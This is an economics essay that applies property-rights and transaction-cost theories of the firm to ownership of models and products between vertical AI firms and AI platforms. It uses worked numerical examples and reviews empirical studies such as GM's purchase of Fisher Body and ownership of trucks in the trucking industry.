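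**Complementary assets belong together.** Suppose that the yacht's hull and galley are separate assets, each useless without the other. Other customers can now use the yacht, and the tycoon can also make an investment worth 240. If the skipper owns the hull and the chef owns the galley, each needs the other's consent, so each would get 120 from their own investment. The tycoon needs both of them and would get 80. If the chef owns both assets, the chef keeps the full 240 from their own investment. The tycoon gets 120, because only the chef's agreement is now needed. The skipper still gets 120, having needed the chef's agreement already. Giving the chef both assets therefore increases the chef's and the tycoon's incentives to invest and leaves the skipper's unchanged.

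The result also holds for V and P. If each company's assets were useless without the other's, separate ownership would leave both with outside returns of 0 and a net joint gain of only $30 million. It would be better for either company to own everything.

The same reasoning counts against joint ownership in which each side has a veto. Neither V nor P could use any of the assets after a split, so the net joint gain would again be $30 million, less than under any arrangement in the table. Hart and Moore note that this conclusion may not hold if the parties invest in improving the assets rather than their own skills.

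**Independent assets should have separate owners.** Suppose instead that P's assets would add nothing to what V could earn on its own. If V bought them, its outside return would stay at 2 and it would still invest 5. P's investment would fall from 3 to 2 because P would have lost its assets, and the net joint gain would fall from $35 million to $33.5 million. When an owner's other assets and skills add nothing to an asset, the people who use that asset simply have one more person to share their gains with. This is how the theory explains what limits the size of firms. As a company grows, it eventually acquires assets that have little to do with those it already has, and the people who work with the new assets lose some of their reason to invest.

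Ownership also affects the incentives of employees who don't own the assets they work with. A worker who needs a machine has reason to learn skills that its owner will value, because the two will later bargain over pay. Hart compared this worker with a grocer, who has much less reason to learn what one customer wants. An employer can keep the assets and hire someone else to work with them, while a dissatisfied customer can only shop elsewhere.

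After a merger, the acquired company's staff need only the new owner's agreement to use both companies' assets, which encourages them to invest. But if their work also depends on their former boss's knowledge, they now need two people's agreement instead of one, which discourages investment. Hart and Moore conclude that an acquisition does the most harm to staff whose old boss is hard to replace.

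### How the theory differs from Williamson's

In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties always reach an efficient agreement after investing, so the whole loss comes from what they invested beforehand. Williamson was mainly concerned with the haggling that follows investment. Economists sometimes say that Grossman and Hart put Williamson's theory into mathematics, which Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, calls "just plain wrong". Klein and colleagues discussed investment beforehand, but according to Hart they didn't distinguish between investments that a contract can specify and those that it can't.

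Suppose a court could verify both V's and P's investments, so a contract could require the first-best amounts of 8 and 4. Under the property-rights theory, the companies would get the full $40 million whoever owned the assets. But with separate ownership, they would still have $56 million to argue over, which is their joint value of $80 million minus outside options totalling $24 million. If haggling destroyed a quarter of that, they would lose $14 million. That loss would be a reason to integrate in Williamson's theory, but not in Grossman and Hart's.

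Now suppose that haggling costs nothing but a court can't verify the investments. Williamson's concern about haggling disappears, but separate ownership still produces $5 million less than the first best, because both companies invest too little.

The theories also require different evidence. Gibbons explains that Williamson's argument leads economists to expect more integration when quasi-rents are larger, whatever kind of investment created them. But larger quasi-rents show only that separate ownership costs more, so the prediction also requires an account of what integration costs. Economists applying the property-rights theory need to know which investments no contract can specify, who makes them, and how much each investor's return depends on access to the assets, and they can't learn any of this from the size of the quasi-rent.

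Williamson expected that managers would settle disputes inside a company by giving instructions. In the property-rights theory, the owner and the employee still bargain after a merger, but the employee has a weaker outside option. Gibbons adds that ownership can prevent only haggling that depends on things an owner can take over. A factory's new owner can stop its manager from threatening to close it, but can't stop an engineer from threatening to withhold know-how.

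Ellingsen and Miettinen combine parts of both theories. In their model, as in Grossman and Hart's, ownership gives bargaining power. It matters even though a court can verify every investment, because haggling is wasteful. They find that a buyer should own the asset and employ the supplier when sunk costs are large and the asset is highly specific. They also include competition, which the property-rights theory leaves out. A buyer can sometimes protect itself by getting a second supplier to invest, though this means duplicating the asset.

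Moore, who helped develop the property-rights theory, later wrote that inefficiency after the investment seems even more important in practice than hold-up. The two problems can make each other worse. Suppose that V and P can't contract over their investments and haggling destroys a quarter of what they gain by agreeing. Under separate ownership, both would invest less than before, and their net joint gain would fall from $35 million to about $24.4 million. If V owned everything but still had to haggle with P's former owner, the net joint gain would fall from $37.5 million to about $31.2 million. The advantage of V's ownership would therefore grow from $2.5 million to almost $7 million, largely because V's stronger outside option leaves less to haggle over.

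## Where would integration restore investment, and where would it reduce it?

In the property-rights theory, a purchase gives the buyer more reason to invest and the seller less. Integration therefore helps when the buyer's extra investment is worth more than the investment the seller gives up.

The table applies the investment rule to the vertical AI firm (V) and the platform (P), starting with the original example. Each figure is the net joint gain in millions of dollars. First-best investment would produce $40 million in every row.

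| Situation | Separate owners | V owns all | P owns all |
|---|---|---|---|
| V's investment matters most | 35 | 37.5 | 31.875 |
| P's investment matters most | 35 | 31.875 | 37.5 |
| The assets work well apart | 39.375 | 37.5 | 31.875 |
| Neither side's assets work without the other's | 30 | 37.5 | 31.875 |
| V's assets need P's, but P's don't need V's | 31.5 | 37.5 | 31.875 |

### When the vertical firm should own the model

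The vertical firm's investment matters most where the product's quality depends mainly on what the firm learns, such as how lawyers check an indemnity clause. As in the original example, the vertical firm should then own the model it needs.

This prediction doesn't extend to a general model such as GPT-6 Astra, because firms in other fields depend on it too. Suppose an accounting AI firm can add $9 million of value by spending $4 million to tune its product to the model. If P owns the model, the accounting firm bargains only with P, gets half the value, or $4.5 million, and invests. If a legal AI firm owned the model but nobody could run it without P's researchers, the accounting firm would need both the legal firm and P to agree. Its share would fall to a third, or $3 million, and it wouldn't invest.

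Hart and Moore call an asset *idiosyncratic* to one party if it makes no difference to anyone else's return on investment, and they prove that this party should own it. A model trained only to review contracts comes close to meeting this definition.

V can also build such a model instead of buying P's. V would then have an alternative to P's model, and P would keep its own assets. With outside returns of 6 and 2, V would invest 7 and P would invest 3, for a net joint gain of $39 million before the cost of the new model. Building would beat buying if the model cost less than $1.5 million, and would beat doing nothing if it cost less than $4 million.

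An outside option affects bargaining even if nobody takes it, so V wouldn't have to use the model in production. Harvey's Tenet is still a research preview, but it might already give Harvey more reason to invest in its work with OpenAI, provided both companies believe Harvey could run its product on Tenet.

### When the platform should own the product

If the two parties' numbers are swapped, each unit of P's investment adds $8 million and each unit of V's adds $4 million. If P then owns everything, P invests 7, V's former owner invests 2, and the net joint gain is $37.5 million. V's former owner would have invested 3 as an independent, but that investment now matters less.

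P's work probably matters most in tasks that depend on general planning and are easy to check. Hydari and Muzaffar give document classification and first-pass summaries as examples of work that a vertical firm can offer as *components*, which other companies' agents call. The same firm may also do work that someone must take responsibility for. For example, it may offer citation checking as a component and also draft court briefs, which need a lawyer's approval. The theory could then imply different owners for the two products, but buying the whole firm would put both under one owner.

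A purchase also helps only if the platform can use what it buys. Grossman and Hart give the example of a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer. The client may be no better able to get a special service from the lawyer, because owning the firm's office doesn't give the client ownership of the lawyer's skill.

A platform that buys a vertical firm, as SpaceX did with Cursor, faces the same risk if the product is useless without the engineers who built it. In the example with swapped numbers, P's outside return would stay at 2 after the purchase instead of rising to 6, while the engineers' would fall to 0. The net joint gain would drop from $35 million to $33.5 million, because the purchase would reduce the engineers' incentive to invest without increasing P's.

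### When the two should stay separate

Now suppose each company does well on its own if it keeps its assets. V's outside return is then 6 and P's is 3, but either return falls to 0 if the company owns nothing. Under separate ownership, V invests 7 and P invests 3.5, which leaves their joint surplus $0.625 million below the first best.

In this example, a purchase would only reduce investment. If V buys P's assets, V's outside return stays at 6 and P's investment falls to 2. If P buys V's assets, P's outside return does not rise and V's investment falls to 4.

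This most closely matches a vertical firm that has tested its product on several suppliers' models and buys from a supplier with many other customers. Grossman and Hart also found that separate ownership is close to the first best if each company's benefit depends mainly on its own later decisions. A vertical firm that deals with an orchestrator meets this condition less well, because its income depends heavily on how the orchestrator routes requests.

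### When one side can't manage alone

At the other extreme, assets that are useless apart should have a single owner. Hart and Moore give the examples of a lock and its key, and a list of clients' names and the list of their addresses. A close equivalent in AI is a connector and a private interface that the platform built only for that connector. In the table, V is the better owner only because its investment matters more.

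Dependence usually runs one way, however. An adapter is useless without its base model, which works without the adapter. A small vertical firm may likewise be unable to sell anything without an orchestrator that barely depends on it. V's outside return is then 0 even before any purchase, while P's is 2. V invests 4, P invests 3, and the net joint gain is $31.5 million.

If P then buys V, the gain rises slightly, to $31.875 million. The purchase doesn't reduce V's investment, because V already had no alternative to fall back on. The gain fell from $35 million to $31.5 million before the purchase, so anyone judging the purchase by what happens afterwards would find it harmless, even if V had invested more before it became so dependent.

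Williamson's theory would also favour integration here, because dependence creates large quasi-rents. But it gives less guidance on which firm should buy the other, and that choice makes a difference of more than $5 million in this example.

### Should the vertical firm keep its accountability assets?

Hydari and Muzaffar use property-rights theory to advise vertical firms on what to keep. The orchestrator usually controls the interface, the routing and the relationship with the user, and no contract can foresee every change the orchestrator might make to them. A vertical firm whose returns depend on those changes has little reason to invest. They conclude that the firm can let the interface move to the orchestrator but should keep control of its accountability assets, which are useful with any orchestrator.

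The theory supports both halves of the advice if these assets really are that general. Suppose V's investment would be worth as much with another orchestrator as with P, provided V owns the evidence systems it works with. V's outside return is then 8, the same as its return with P, so V invests the first-best amount. If P keeps its own assets and an outside return of 2, the net joint gain is $39.5 million. It would fall to $38 million if V also bought P's planning agent, and to $31.875 million if P owned everything.

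Accountability assets are less clearly general. In their main argument, Hydari and Muzaffar call them *cospecialized*, the economist David Teece's term for an asset and an innovation that depend on each other. In their appendix, they write that the assets don't depend on any single orchestrator. Both can be true, because an evidence trail may be useless without the vertical firm's own review software and still work with any company's agent. In that case, one company should own both the trail and the software. But if only one orchestrator's agent can read the trail, the trail is tied to that orchestrator, and the theory no longer implies that the vertical firm should own it.

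A firm can end up in that position by accident. Hydari and Muzaffar warn that when a firm turns its product into a callable tool, the orchestrator may be left with the record of calls and the screen where a professional signs off. Control then passes to the orchestrator without a sale, so the vertical firm isn't paid for it.

The advice also assumes that accountability assets determine investment. Suppose V invests in both evidence systems and tuning a connector to P's agent. Each unit of either investment adds $4 million to the joint value, with the same cost rule as before. If V owns the evidence systems and they work equally well elsewhere, V invests 4 units in them instead of 2, which adds $2 million to the net joint gain. The connector is worthless elsewhere, so V still invests only 2 units in it, and the companies forgo the $2 million they would gain if V invested 4.

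If each unit of work on the connector added $8 million, the loss on that work would be $8 million, and keeping the evidence systems would still recover only $2 million. Owning its evidence trails, however valuable they are, therefore gives little protection to a firm whose success depends mostly on one orchestrator's agent.

Hydari and Muzaffar also argue that only the vertical firm has reason to invest in evidence systems. An orchestrator's planning engine can be used in many fields, but evidence systems built for auditors are no use to doctors. However, Microsoft and OpenAI now sell products made specifically for lawyers, so orchestrators evidently invest in single fields. If they also invest in evidence systems, ownership by the vertical firm will discourage that investment, and the right owner depends on whose investment adds more value.

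Part of their case concerns profit rather than investment. Teece's example is EMI, which invented the CT scanner but lost the market to companies such as GE and Siemens that were better at manufacturing and at selling to hospitals. If rivals can easily copy a legal AI firm's drafting tool, the firm might similarly earn more by owning the evidence trail. Higher profit is a good reason to own the trail, but it doesn't show that the firm will invest more, because adding a fixed amount to the firm's outside option leaves its investment unchanged.

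Hydari and Muzaffar would accept control by the vertical firm, the customer or the regulated profession. Hart and Moore's result about indispensable people gives a way to choose among them. A law firm's record of who approved a client's merger documents is no use to anyone without the law firm, so the law firm should own it. The vertical firm loses nothing under this arrangement, because it needs the law firm's agreement anyway and gets half of the value its work on the record adds. If the orchestrator owned the record, three parties would have to agree and the vertical firm would get a third. The vertical firm should own review software that serves hundreds of law firms, because no single customer is indispensable to it.

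These answers can change. Hydari and Muzaffar note that lawyers once reviewed documents by hand in large cases and now rely much more on software. If courts accepted statistical checks of an agent's work in place of a lawyer's approval, the lawyer would become less indispensable, and the case for leaving the record with the law firm would weaken.

### When leaving ends the talks

The investment rule assumes that an outside option always affects the bargain. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, showed that this is right if each side can earn money elsewhere while the talks continue. If taking the outside option ends the talks for good, the option affects the bargain only when it is worth more than half of what the two sides would earn together. Its holder then gets exactly what the option is worth, and the other side gets the rest.

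De Meza and Lockwood (2003), in *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, illustrate this with the skipper and the chef. The skipper can spend 11 on researching a route, which raises the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100. If he owned the yacht and sailed alone, he would earn 50 without the research and 60 with it. If he didn't own it, he would earn 20 either way. The chef could earn 50 alone with the yacht and 20 without it. The skipper's gain from doing the research, before its cost, is:

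| Owner of the yacht | If outside options always count | If leaving ends the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 15 | 10 |
| Chef | 10 | 20 |

If outside options always affect the bargain, the skipper does the research only if he owns the yacht. This reverses if taking an outside option means ending the talks, and he then does the research only if the chef owns the yacht. If he owned it, he would receive the value of his outside option, which the research raises by only 10. If the chef owns it, she receives 50 whatever he does, so he keeps the whole increase of 20.

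The same change has a less drastic effect on V and P in the original example. If V owns everything, its option is worth more than half of the joint value, so V receives 6 per unit of its own investment and invests 6. P keeps everything its investment adds, so it invests the first-best 4. The net joint gain is $38 million, compared with $30 million under separate ownership or ownership by P, where neither side's option is large enough to affect the bargain. V should still own everything, but the sale now encourages the seller, P, to invest, so the usual trade-off between the buyer's incentive and the seller's disappears.

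According to *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?*, other predictions can reverse, so that independent assets should sometimes have one owner and strictly complementary assets should sometimes have two.

De Meza and Lockwood thought it implausible that ownership would usually discourage investment, and in 2003 they suggested why it might not. Suppose the skipper also alters the keel so that the yacht can enter more ports. This raises his total cost to 16 and makes the yacht worth 10 more to whoever owns it if the two part ways. If the chef owns the yacht, his work also improves her outside option, and he gains only 10, which is less than his cost. If he owns it, he gains 20, which is more than his cost. So he should again own the yacht, even though leaving ends the talks.

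A vertical firm's work often stays with the platform. When lawyers correct an agent's drafts, for example, the platform's orchestrator may learn from the corrections, and the platform may keep the benefit after the vertical firm leaves. This strengthens the case for the vertical firm to own whatever it improves.

The appropriate bargaining rule depends on what the vertical firm can do while it negotiates. A firm that runs its product on Claude while discussing a return to OpenAI's models earns money during the talks, so the original rule fits. A firm that would have to sign an exclusive contract with Anthropic can't easily return to OpenAI, so the other rule fits. The original rule probably fits model supply better, because many firms can already switch between suppliers.

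Ownership can also encourage a firm to seek a larger share of existing gains instead of creating new ones. A legal AI firm might, for instance, build a connector for Gemini that it never intends to use, just to get better terms from Microsoft. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note that taking assets away from someone can improve their investments by discouraging this kind of effort.

### Access in place of ownership

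Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access to a critical resource can motivate people better than owning it. Access gives power only to someone who makes the right investment, whereas an owner has power without making it. Ownership can also discourage the owner from specialising.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a legal AI firm and a platform can earn $10 million together from a model, or $18 million if the firm spends $3 million on specialising. If the firm owned the model, it could earn $8 million elsewhere if it hadn't specialised, but only $4 million if it had. If the two split the gains from staying together equally, the firm would receive $9 million without specialising and $11 million with specialising. The extra $2 million wouldn't cover the $3 million cost, so the firm wouldn't specialise.

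Now suppose the platform owns the model and lets the firm use it. Before specialising, the firm is easy to replace and earns nothing. Afterwards, the platform would get only $10 million with a replacement, so the firm can bargain for half of the remaining $8 million. The firm specialises because it expects to receive this $4 million. It would prefer to own the model, but the two companies together earn more when the platform owns it.

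Early access to an unreleased model could motivate a vertical firm to specialise, but only if specialising made the firm hard to replace. It would therefore be a weak incentive for a firm selling one of two dozen similar legal tools. The firm would also have to trust the platform not to copy its work as soon as it had specialised.

### Why companies own assets

So far we have treated V and P as if each were a single person. In a real company, an engineer who builds a test set for contract review would have more reason to improve it if she owned it herself. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1999), Bengt Holmström asked why such assets belong to companies rather than to the people who work with them.

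He answered that a company that owns many assets can set the rules for everyone who uses them. It can decide pay, tasks and access together, taking into account how one person's work affects another's. If each engineer at a legal AI firm owned a different test set, the firm would have to bargain with all of them before releasing a product, and none would have much reason to make their tests work with the others'.

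*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a large online survey experiment in which full-time US workers contributed less of their knowledge when they learned that data from workplace surveillance could train an AI system to replace their expertise. A vertical firm may similarly keep its hardest cases out of an orchestrator's reach. In the paper's model, letting individuals own their data stops them from withholding it but imposes costs on others.

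### Models and data that both sides can hold

Knowledge does not fit easily into the theory, which deals with physical assets such as printing presses and yachts. Erik Brynjolfsson's *Information Assets, Technology and Organization* (1994) extends the theory to include an "information asset" that someone can own much as they own property.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a similar model to study what happens when AI can capture knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads. In one example, the headquarters of a café chain deals with two local managers. When only the managers know what their customers like, they should own the ovens. Owning an oven without that knowledge would not improve headquarters' outside option, so giving headquarters ownership would weaken the managers' incentive to invest without strengthening anyone else's.

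Once AI has recorded what a manager knows, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the oven. Central ownership is then certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. λ is the return on an extra unit of investment when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together, divided by the return without that coordination. α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could earn alone. To meet this condition, coordination must raise returns by more than 60% if α is 0.2, and by more than 150% if α is 0.5.

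Headquarters must also be able to process all that information. In a version with ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle only five cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Better AI therefore makes central ownership more attractive both by recording local knowledge and by making it easier to use.

By analogy, a platform that learned how lawyers, auditors and doctors check their work could own the tools for all three fields. A vertical firm would then lose the advantage that makes it the better owner today. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that local managers can't work together without headquarters. Two vertical firms can connect their products directly or through a rival orchestrator, so the platform is less essential to them than headquarters is to the local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that professional licensing and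 liability rules may keep some decisions with people close to the work.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move in the other direction. For example, AI could give a café chain's managers what headquarters knows about marketing and supply. The equivalent for a vertical firm would be using AI to build a good planning agent of its own. Goldfarb adds that competition between models, including open ones, would limit their developers' power. The case for central ownership thus depends on whether platforms learn about law faster than legal AI firms learn to build agents.

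Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model still gives each asset a single owner at a time. But two companies can run the same model weights, even though only one can control a printing press. If P gave V a permanent copy of its model, V's outside return would rise to 6 while P kept its return of 2. The net joint gain would be $39 million, as when V builds a model, but without the building cost. If V also gave P a copy of its product and data, P's return might rise to 3 and the gain to $39.375 million. Either arrangement would be better than one company owning everything.

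Platforms have an obvious reason not to hand out copies, since V could use its copy to compete with P. If this competition would cost the two companies a fixed sum of more than $1.5 million between them, they would do better if V owned everything than if V had a copy. If the sum were more than $4 million, even ordinary separate ownership would be better than copying.

A licence can forbid V to resell the model or compete with it, but the licence is an incomplete contract. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some large sellers to make a separate agreement, so Harvey does not hold every residual control right over Tenet. A copy also becomes outdated, and P alone decides whether V receives the next version. A copy protects V best if the old model remains good enough for V's customers during a dispute.

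Once V has shared its data and P has trained a model on it, V can demand the files back but can't easily remove what the model has learned. Legal title to the data then does little for V's bargaining position. A limit on training, agreed before V shares any data, protects V better.

A merger might not solve this problem. Van Alstyne, Brynjolfsson and Madnick, in *Why Not One Big Database?*, observe that managers within a single organisation often refuse to share information because it has become too valuable to give away. If P bought V to combine V's legal data with its own model, the legal team might still hold back its best examples for fear of losing influence once the model had learned from them.

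## Does evidence from other industries support the two theories?

Economists have tested Williamson's theory much more often than the property-rights theory, mostly in manufacturing. A typical study records which parts or services companies make and which they buy, then checks whether they are more likely to make the specific ones.

### Car parts and coal

Kirk Monteverde and David Teece studied 133 car parts at General Motors (GM) and Ford in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982). They reasoned that whoever develops a part acquires know-how that other suppliers lack and so becomes hard to replace. The more engineering effort a part required, the more likely the carmaker was to produce it in-house. Carmakers were also more likely to produce a part in-house if no other carmaker used it.

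A connector tuned to one platform's agent is specific in much the same way, because its value lies mainly in know-how. But Lafontaine and Slade (2007) point out in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* that engineering effort also reflects how complex a part is, and that the effects of specificity and complexity are hard to separate. A carmaker could also realistically make most of its own parts, whereas a legal AI firm can't build its own GPT-6 Astra. Equally specific investments may therefore lead to less integration in AI.

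Long contracts can sometimes replace integration. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), Paul Joskow examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. After controlling for other differences, he found that power plants built beside the mine that supplied them had contracts more than a decade longer than those of other plants.

This supports the idea that businesses commit for longer when they have more to lose from renegotiating. AI companies would find long contracts harder to use, because AI models soon go out of date, while a power plant burns much the same fuel for decades.

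### A survey of the evidence

Lafontaine and Slade collected studies like these from many industries. The table shows how many found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Some studies appear in more than one row.

| Kind of specificity | Studies | Significantly more integration | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Human | 7 | 6 | 1 |
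| Dedicated assets | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Site | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The last row concerns inputs that must arrive on schedule, such as a ship component whose absence holds up the rest of the work.

Lafontaine and Slade call the evidence for Williamson's theory overwhelming, but they note that most measures of specificity come from interviews and questionnaires. They add that most studies compare companies at a single moment, so ownership may lead to specificity rather than the other way around. For example, a carmaker that already makes its own door panels can make their design highly specific because it has no supplier to fear.

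The theory requires both specificity and incomplete contracts, but few studies have tested the two together. Those studies supported the theory. Researchers have also rarely measured the haggling that integration is supposed to prevent.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

In 1926 GM completed its purchase of Fisher Body, which made car bodies. Roider describes the case as the leading example for both theories, but economists still disagree about whether any hold-up took place.

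In 1919 GM paid $27.6 million for 60% of the shares in Fisher Body, which six brothers ran, and the companies signed a ten-year supply contract. GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies (those with a fixed roof) from Fisher at Fisher's variable costs, such as labour and transport, plus 17.6%. The exclusive commitment kept GM from threatening to leave after Fisher had invested. It also meant GM couldn't switch suppliers, so the contract set a price formula to keep Fisher from overcharging.

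GM's majority stake gave it little control. For the first five years, nobody could vote GM's shares without the consent of the brothers' side. GM named only half of Fisher's directors and two of the seven members of its executive committee. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the brothers kept most of the residual control rights.

In their original 1978 account, Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that the formula failed when demand for closed bodies soared, and that Fisher refused to put its plants next to GM's. Klein later added that Fisher deliberately used too much labour. An example with invented figures shows why it might have done so. Suppose a body takes $100 of labour, and a machine costing $10 a body would reduce this to $80, a net saving of $10. Without the machine, GM pays $117.60 and Fisher keeps $17.60 after wages. With it, GM pays $94.08 and Fisher keeps only $4.08 after paying for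 labour and the machine.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found that Fisher had built one plant after another beside GM's. The claim about labour also lacks support, since Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, found no evidence that Fisher was deliberately inefficient and some evidence that it used the latest methods. Brooks had worked as Coase's research assistant on the case, but Klein now accepts that Fisher didn't put its plants in the wrong places.

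In a revised account, *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) argued that the contract worked well until 1924 and then broke down. By his count, 12 of the 14 assembly plants that Fisher added between 1919 and 1924 were near GM's. But GM's output rose by 42% in 1925 and 48% in 1926, while buyers switched rapidly to closed cars. Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled in two years.

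The 17.6% markup was probably meant to cover Fisher's plant and overheads. Suppose Fisher initially spent $50 million a year on labour and other variable costs and $8.8 million a year on its plants. The markup would exactly cover the plants. If variable costs then tripled but plant costs only doubled, the markup would bring in $26.4 million a year, against plant costs of $17.6 million. Fisher would gain $8.8 million a year without breaking any promise.

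GM also wanted Fisher to build a large plant in Flint, Michigan, next to the factory that assembled Buicks. Fisher preferred to keep making Buick bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away, where it also supplied Chrysler. GM paid the transport costs plus 17.6%. Alfred Sloan, GM's president, later testified that buying the rest of Fisher had been "a must". Once GM owned all of Fisher, it quickly acquired a plant in Flint, and the Detroit plant closed.

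Klein considers the purchase price a payment to end the hold-up. The brothers received about $65 million for a stake that represented $28.6 million of Fisher's net assets. The difference is weak evidence for his view, because a fast-growing company is usually worth more than its net assets.

Coase replied that the Fisher brothers had good reasons to stay in Detroit, where they could serve other customers more cheaply. He also thought it absurd that men in senior positions at GM would deliberately harm it. By Klein's figures, however, the brothers owned about 20% of Fisher and only 1.6% of GM. If $1 million moved from GM to Fisher, they would gain about $200,000 through their Fisher stake and lose at most $16,000 through their GM stake.

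Coase made a better argument using another GM supplier, A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee. Much of its equipment was specific to GM, yet the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. So specificity alone doesn't make integration necessary.

In *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber questioned whether the investments were specific, because the bodies had wooden frames under their metal skins. Klein answered that closed bodies still needed expensive dies for each model. According to *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber thought GM bought Fisher to coordinate production and inventories. Klein's reply is persuasive on specificity, but it doesn't rule out their explanation for the merger.

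Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argues that GM merged with Fisher Body mainly to keep the Fisher brothers' expertise and to settle how to finance new plants. On his account, the real hold-up came after the merger. In 1933 and 1934 the brothers threatened to leave together unless GM gave them options on 200,000 of its shares. GM granted options on 100,000, which Klein values at about $1 million. Klein replies that if this was hold-up, so was the dispute over Flint, because both times the brothers exploited investments GM had already made.

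Klein (2007) argued in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors* that Fisher had made GM pay for half of the investment in new body plants while collecting a markup meant to cover Fisher's own capital. Brooks considers Fisher's demands reasonable, because building smaller plants beside GM's would have weakened Fisher's position with other carmakers. Goldberg (2008) argued in *Lawyers asleep at the wheel?* that the 1919 contract was never legally enforceable because Fisher hadn't really promised anything in return, which would mean GM was less trapped than Klein supposes.

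The original story is wrong about the plants, and calling the Flint dispute hold-up requires a judgement about the brothers' motives. But Fisher's reluctance to build in Flint fits the theory even if the brothers behaved honourably. The contract had only about four years left, and Klein himself notes that GM could have held Fisher up when it expired. Fisher declined to make a specific investment that would have left it exposed, and the investment went ahead once the two companies had one owner.

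The episode Freeland describes fits the property-rights theory, in which buying a factory doesn't transfer the skills of the people who run it. The 1919 contract is also a warning to AI companies that agree on a fixed percentage, because a formula that is fair at one volume of business can become very unfair when the volume triples.

### Why support for one theory may not support the other

Economists have often treated a link between specificity and integration as evidence for both theories. Whinston (2003) challenged this in *On the Transaction Cost Determinants of Vertical Integration*, because in the property-rights theory integration depends on whose investment creates the quasi-rents as well as how large they are.

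The worked case of the vertical firm V and the platform P illustrates the difference. With the original numbers, P's purchase of V would reduce their net joint gain by about $3.1 million. If each unit of P's investment adds $20 million to the joint value instead of $4 million, the quasi-rent (the joint value minus both outside options) under separate ownership rises from $36 million to $228 million, and the purchase increases the net joint gain by about $0.9 million.

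Suppose each unit of V's investment adds $24 million instead of $8 million. The quasi-rent rises further, to $292 million, but P's purchase of V would now cost the two companies about $11.1 million. In this case, V should buy P, or the two should stay separate if V can't afford to.

A researcher who measured only quasi-rents would expect P to buy V in both cases. Monteverde and Teece's result therefore supports Williamson's theory, but it can't confirm Grossman, Hart and Moore's without evidence on whether the carmaker's or the supplier's investment mattered more. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* argues that high specificity can even favour separate ownership when outside options matter and the parties invest in several ways.

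### Whose investment matters?

A better test of the property-rights theory measures the two sides' investments separately. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2004; journal version 2010) did this in *Vertical Integration and Technology* with data on British manufacturing plants, using research spending to measure how much each side's technology mattered. Integration was more common where the producer's industry was research-intensive and less common where the supplier's was. Both patterns were stronger when the supplier's goods made up a large part of the producer's costs.

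Williamson's theory doesn't easily explain why research by suppliers should discourage integration. The property-rights theory does explain it, if producers usually buy their suppliers rather than the reverse. In AI, however, the model supplier usually has the money to buy the vertical firm, so more valuable research by the supplier could favour integration. The British result therefore can't simply be applied to AI.

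Shoe retailing provides similar evidence. Christopher Woodruff's *Non-contractible Investments and Vertical Integration in the Mexican Footwear Industry* (2002) found that where fashions changed often, manufacturers were less likely to own the shops that sold their shoes. This is the only significant negative result in the table above. Frequent changes make it more important for the retailer to understand its customers, and an independent retailer has more reason to learn what they want.

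A legal AI firm has a similar role because it is closer to the customer than the model supplier is. By analogy, the case for the firm's independence should be strongest where rules and working practices change quickly.

Evidence from franchising supports the same conclusion. Lafontaine and Slade found that chains own fewer of their outlets when the local operator's effort matters more, and own more when the chain's brand or training matters more. They consider this consistent with the property-rights theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people work harder when they keep the profits.

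George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied what happened in trucking when better monitoring made contracts easier to write. A driver who owns the truck has reason to look after it, while a company that owns it can't easily see how an employee drives. But an owner-driver can also spend time looking for other loads just to bargain for better pay. On-board computers record how drivers operate their trucks, so companies can reward careful driving directly.

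Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) found that driver ownership declined where American truckers adopted these computers. The decline was larger for trips on which drivers had more reason to drive badly or to bargain in this way. This is some of the best evidence for the property-rights theory, because it follows changes over time in what a contract could cover. But companies chose which trucks to equip, so other differences between the trucks may explain part of the result.

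*Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003) examined whether businesses shipped goods in their own trucks or hired a carrier. Computers that improved drivers' incentives led businesses to use their own trucks more. Lafontaine and Slade note that this shift was greatest where drivers also handled cargo. Features that helped dispatchers find loads for trucks led businesses to hire carriers more, because a carrier with many customers could make better use of those features.

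AI platforms could cause both kinds of change. If an orchestrator could measure how reliably a contract-review tool works, it could pay for reliability directly, and the tool's maker would have less need to own it as an incentive. But an orchestrator that got better at matching tools with tasks would become more useful to many independent firms, which would favour keeping them separate.

### Software developers and platform entry

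App developers resemble vertical AI firms more closely than car-part suppliers do. App developers build for a platform that sets the rules and may launch a competing product. Like most vertical AI firms, they also accept the platform's public terms without negotiating.

Wen Wen and Feng Zhu studied Android developers in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (2019). When it became more likely that Google would enter their market, developers updated the affected apps less and raised their prices. Both effects grew once Google entered. The developers shifted their efforts to new apps and to apps that Google didn't threaten.

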